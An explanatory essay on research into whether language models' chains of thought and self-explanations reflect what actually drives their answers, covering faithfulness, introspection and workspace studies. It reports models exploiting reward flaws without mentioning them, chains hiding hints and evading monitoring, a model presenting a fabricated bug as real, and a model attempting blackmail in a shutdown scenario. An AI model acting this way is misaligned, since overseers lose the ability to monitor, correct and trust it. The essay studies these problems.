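Researchers test whether a chain of thought controls the answer by editing the chain. They might change "3.00" to "3.30" and have the model continue from there. If the answer changes to the other train, the chain was controlling it. They can also cut the chain short. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the rest of the chain.

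In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran tests of this kind and found that whether the chain of thought mattered depended on the task. Writing one changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier questions. The models they tested are now long out of date.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, which used questions whose answers would normally include a particular item, such as Albert Einstein. The researchers inserted a line the model had not written into its reasoning, giving it a reason to leave Einstein out, for example that pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models tended not to report this afterwards.

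This is *mutual influence*, and it faces the same objection as the human evidence, because the researchers supplied the inserted line and it still affected the answer. A chain of thought seems to control the answer the way notes on a desk control what their reader does next.

The link between explanation and answer can be closer when a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing. If the intermediate results exist only in the chain of thought, removing the chain removes both the explanation and the answer, as with the same-mechanism robot. But the chain still contains only results and doesn't describe how the model's layers compute each new step from the previous ones. People who think aloud during mental arithmetic also state results without describing how they compute them.

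### Hints that the chain leaves out

A chain of thought that controls the answer may still omit other influences on it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the pattern.

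Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 39% for DeepSeek R1. In a separate experiment, they trained models on tasks with a flaw that gave full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

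*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the chain from the final answer that a user sees. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open model, the hint appeared in these places:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Almost 88% of the chains here mentioned the hint, but that doesn't establish that they were far more informative than those in Chen's study. This study counted a mention whenever certain keywords appeared, so "the professor thinks it's C, but let me check" would count even though it doesn't acknowledge that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The models and hints also differed. Comparing the chains with the final answers within this study is safer, and it shows that the final answer often omits something the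 same model wrote moments earlier.

An omission is a failure of *agreement*, but it is weak evidence about whether the same mechanism produces the answer and the explanation. The robot that used one mechanism for both also left out the heat when it had room for only one reason. A chain of thought may report some real steps but omit the influence that made the model take those steps instead of others.

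In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic observed this happening inside a model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it had no means of working out, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation ending in 4. Inside the network, it had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to the cosine that would produce it. Each written step helped produce the next, so the steps did help control the answer, but they presented the reasoning in the wrong direction.

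The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, reports that the model's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what its chain contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show how often chains mislead in ordinary use. Still, the more a model can adjust its chain for a reader, the more the chain resembles Kurzban's press secretary, and a fluent explanation becomes weaker evidence of what drives the model's answers.

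### Adding one way and describing another

The same 2025 study gives the clearest example of a model that does one thing and describes another. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced which internal features led to its answer, 95. One route estimated the rough size of the sum, while a parallel route used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. The only number that fit both results was 95.

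When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the researchers found no sign that the model had carried anything. The explanation was right that the last digits mattered, because both methods use them, but it was wrong about the rest.

The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had to develop its own way of adding because nobody gave it one that suited its network. If so, its explanation of how it added comes from public knowledge, like the everyday theories that Nisbett and Wilson described. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, make a similar comparison with the people who explained why they chose a face they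 had actually rejected.

This result counts against *same mechanism* and *shared representation*, but only for the method of adding. The model clearly had access to the sum. It also explained its method after answering, and the numbers were small enough to add without writing out steps. If it had added two long numbers in a chain of thought, it might well have written out the step of carrying the 1, and its explanation would then have been accurate.

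### Could an outsider have given the same answer?

A model trained on most of what people have written about computers and minds can describe itself plausibly without access to its own states. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan discussed a model that wrote a short text and then estimated its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. The model inferred that the setting was probably low because its text was fairly conventional. Comsa and Shanahan considered this a modest kind of introspection. Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text, and that introspection should require some advantage over an outsider. Nisbett and Wilson had set the same requirement for people.

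Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald had already applied it to grammar. A model's internal probabilities show which of two sentences it favours, and they checked whether its answers to direct questions about the sentences matched those probabilities. Across 21 open models, a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities, but predicted them no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

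Felix Binder and colleagues got a different result in 2024 by training models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second letter of their reply to a prompt. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, so that it had the same evidence. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about 32% of the time after being trained on Llama's behaviour. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a longer piece of writing. Self-prediction may also work better because the model starts to produce the reply and reads off the letter, which is a kind of self-access but would not reveal why the reply begins as it does.

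In 2025, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues tested something closer to models' reasons by adapting the study of homes and films that Morris had led. They assigned random weights to the features of many kinds of option, such as flats, loans and holidays, and trained GPT-4o and a smaller model on choices that followed those weights. The training examples never stated the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers correlated with the trained weights at about 0.5. After the models were trained to report weights for some kinds of choice, the correlation rose to about 0.75 for kinds they had not been trained to report on.

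Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from common sense about flats. This is a stricter control than any in the human studies, where people's tastes are partly predictable. Training that changed the weights also changed the reports, as expected if explanation and control share a representation.

Other processes could produce the same result, though. A model could run through a few imaginary choices internally and infer from them how much weight it gives each feature. Or training might have taught it two separate things, a habit of choosing flats with high ceilings and a fact that it likes high ceilings. The study therefore shows that the model's reports agree with its choices in a way that does not depend on public knowledge. This makes it more likely that both draw on a shared representation, but does not demonstrate it. To go further, researchers would have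 to alter the weight given to a feature inside the network while the model was choosing and see whether its report changed to match.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, intervenes inside the network. The method is called *concept injection*:

1. Record the model's internal activity while it processes a concept, such as the ocean, and subtract its average activity for other concepts. The difference is a pattern that stands for "ocean".
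2. Start a new conversation that has nothing to do with the ocean. Tell the model that researchers may have planted a thought in it, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activity while it processes the question.
4. See whether it reports a planted thought, and whether it names the right one.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did both on about 20% of trials. *Introspection or entropy?*, a critique that re-examines the method in open models, points out that this figure is for the best layer and injection strength. Weak injections had no effect, and overly strong ones made the output incoherent. On trials without an injection, the models almost never claimed to notice one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate hit rates, with no false alarms. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant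 that companies train it to be, and they conclude that it comes mostly from this later training rather than from learning to predict text.

The lack of false alarms shows that the model does not simply tend to claim strange experiences. But false alarms are measured on trials without an injection, so injections could still make the model say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether 1 + 1 makes 3, and found that injections did not make the model say yes.

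The outsider objection has less force here than against reports of temperature, because a model that reports the injection at the start of its reply has not yet written anything about the ocean from which it could infer the injection. But the model's report that something was injected may have a different source from its naming of the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment extensively in large open models. These models could often detect that something was wrong without identifying what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things like an apple. They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the correct concept.

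So these models seem to have had something like the robot's "other fault" message and to have guessed what the fault was. Such an alarm involves a *shared representation* in a very weak sense, because a disturbance inside the network directly affects the report. It would be of little use in explaining an action, which requires knowing the cause. Training may help. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a much smaller model learned to name injected concepts, including some that were not used in training, such as a volcano. A report that researchers have trained a model to give is harder to interpret, but naming new concepts correctly requires more than memorising the answers.

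Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to testing self-explanation. He asked a model what word first came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, but wrote its reply himself, using the irrelevant word "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and said the word was an accident. In other trials, he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity from before the reply, and the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it.

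The text was identical in both cases, so an outsider reading the conversation could not have told the cases apart. The model's judgement about whether it had meant the word drew on a record of its earlier activity, the kind of record that people in the photograph experiments mostly failed to use. But the reason it then gave was a confabulation, so being able to tell whether one intended something does not mean being able to tell why.

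### One set of words for reporting and reasoning

Concept injection tests whether a model can report an internal state, but not whether the model also uses that state to work out its answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tests both by looking for representations that a model is ready to put into words and then checking what else those representations do.

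Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. Write h for the list of numbers at one layer and h_final for the list at the last layer, which determines the next token. The lens for that layer is

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The derivative measures how much a small change in each number of h would change each number of h_final, for the current token and later ones. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts to get J, which removes effects that depend on one particular text. They then multiply h by J and apply the model's usual last step to get a ranking of the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. "Spider" can rank high even if the model never says it.

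Each word in the vocabulary has its own pattern of activity, and the researchers call combinations of a few of these patterns, typically up to 25, the *J-space*. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a first set of experiments, on reports, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby and changed nothing else, the model answered "rugby". This is unsurprising because they had picked the patterns for their effect on what the model says.

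Other experiments tested reasoning. When asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Replacing the animal also took effect at an earlier layer than replacing the number, so the spider pattern did not simply contain the answer. Across 50 questions of this type, replacing the pattern produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

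A concept's full pattern in the network is much larger than its part in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore split each pattern into that part and the rest, and replaced one at a time. They counted a replacement as successful for reports if the new concept was among the model's five most likely words, and for reasoning if the new answer was the most likely one.

| What the researchers replaced | Report changed | Reasoning changed |
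|---|---|---|
| The lens patterns themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 or 7% of a concept's variation in the report experiment and roughly 10 to 15% in the reasoning experiment, but it accounted for most of the effect in both. The last row shows that most of the remaining part's effect depended on re-entering the J-space. This is the best evidence so far, in any system, for *shared representation*. The human studies could only infer a common state from what people said and chose, whereas here researchers changed the state and saw both the reports and the reasoning change.

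### What runs outside it

Some of the model's behaviour did not depend on the J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

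If someone had asked this model why it was writing in Spanish, it might have denied that it was, or worked out the language by reading its own text, as anyone else would. The typists were in a similar position, since they reported what the screen showed while their fingers responded to the keys they had pressed. The experiment separates the model's action from its account of the facts behind that action, although both started from the same passage.

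Information can also enter the J-space when a task requires it. To break lines at the right width, a model must track how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model was only continuing a text, and changing any number patterns did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with others in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. A correct answer would not show that the reported number controlled the line break.

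Removing the most active J-space patterns left the model able to classify texts, answer simple factual questions and write fluently, but badly damaged its multi-step reasoning. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it could write a chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues think the model then uses the written text for some of what it would otherwise do in the J-space. If so, a chain of thought is most likely to report what drives the answer when the model needs it to hold intermediate results. This fits the older finding that chains of thought mattered more for algebra than for easy questions.

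The J-space sometimes contains things that the model leaves out of its explanation. The researchers first found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model argued for that option, much as people praised a face they had not chosen. When the opening contained a factual error or misstated another person's preference, the model argued for that claim only 3% of the time. Yet right after the words that committed the model to its rejected option, "BUT" appeared in the lens far more strongly than in any of the comparison conditions.

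Part of the network registered the conflict, but neither the model's explanation nor its choice reflected it. The conflict was poised for report, in Block's sense, even though the model did not report it. Petitmengin and colleagues similarly found that people kept a memory of their real choice that ordinary questioning did not bring out.

### Changing what a model would say

If a model's reasoning uses representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They trained it only on these reflections, not on how to finish the tasks.

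In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test gave the model the role of a program that had failed to find a bug and secretly created one, then asked it for a progress report. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real. After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the lens. When the researchers removed these patterns from the trained model, its score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model made no difference. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive, removing such patterns undid only part of the improvement.

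In the human experiments on stated reasons, people said something and then acted on it. Here the model never produced the reflection in the situation where its behaviour changed, so it could not have been responding to its own words. This result favours a *shared representation* over *mutual influence*, at least on the first test.

Another experiment, which is harder to interpret, used an existing scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed its representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Removing the representations thus changed both what the model wrote and what it did. But the model wrote its reasoning before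 acting, so the missing statement may itself have changed the action. The researchers could have tested this by putting the statement back.

### How much of a workspace is it?

The lens covers only concepts named by a single token, and a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects them. Replacing a country's pattern usually changed answers about its capital or language, but the same method worked poorly for small numbers. In the broadest test, with 16 kinds of question, replacement succeeded in 76 of 192 attempts. Either the model handles some of this information elsewhere, or the lens's patterns for it are slightly wrong.

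Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a larger doubt in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. They accept that some representations are available for both report and flexible reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single stream. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for storytelling might affect what the model says through separate routes, and the lens would pick up both because it selects whatever affects the output. Explanation and control would then still share representations, but in many separate places rather than one common store.

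Some evidence suggests a common store. Certain parts of the network specialise in passing J-space patterns from one token to the next, and disabling the top 1% of them cut the model's detection of injected concepts from 54% to 9%. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the measurements are averages and these parts might carry only some of the patterns. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reports a partial replication on an open model. This matters because most of the main experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

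These experiments tested the model's reports of what it had in mind, such as a sport or a language. None of them asked the model why it did something and checked the reason against the J-space. A direct test would replace "spider" with "ant", let the model answer 6, and ask how it got that number. If it said it had been thinking of an ant, its explanation would reflect the cause of its answer. If it said that spiders have six legs, or made up a different reason, the explanation would come from reading the question and the answer.

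### Reports of experience

These results do not settle whether language models are conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience and claim only that the J-space has several features of what Block calls access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache go further, because their version of workspace theory treats being conscious of something as having it in the workspace. But they note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and that its workspace has not yet shown the full ignition found in brains. Butlin and colleagues call the paper the most significant evidence of its kind so far, but remain highly uncertain. They point out that researchers developed workspace theory to distinguish conscious from unconscious states in people, so it may leave out conditions that every human brain meets and a computer may not, such as being made of living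 cells. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small part of the work on an open model, concludes that it demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of experience.

Asking the model does not help much either. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space patterns in Sonnet 4.5, its language became detached and mechanical both when it described its stream of consciousness and when it described a person opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. The change is therefore weak evidence that the model's reports of experience had depended on some inner state like experience.
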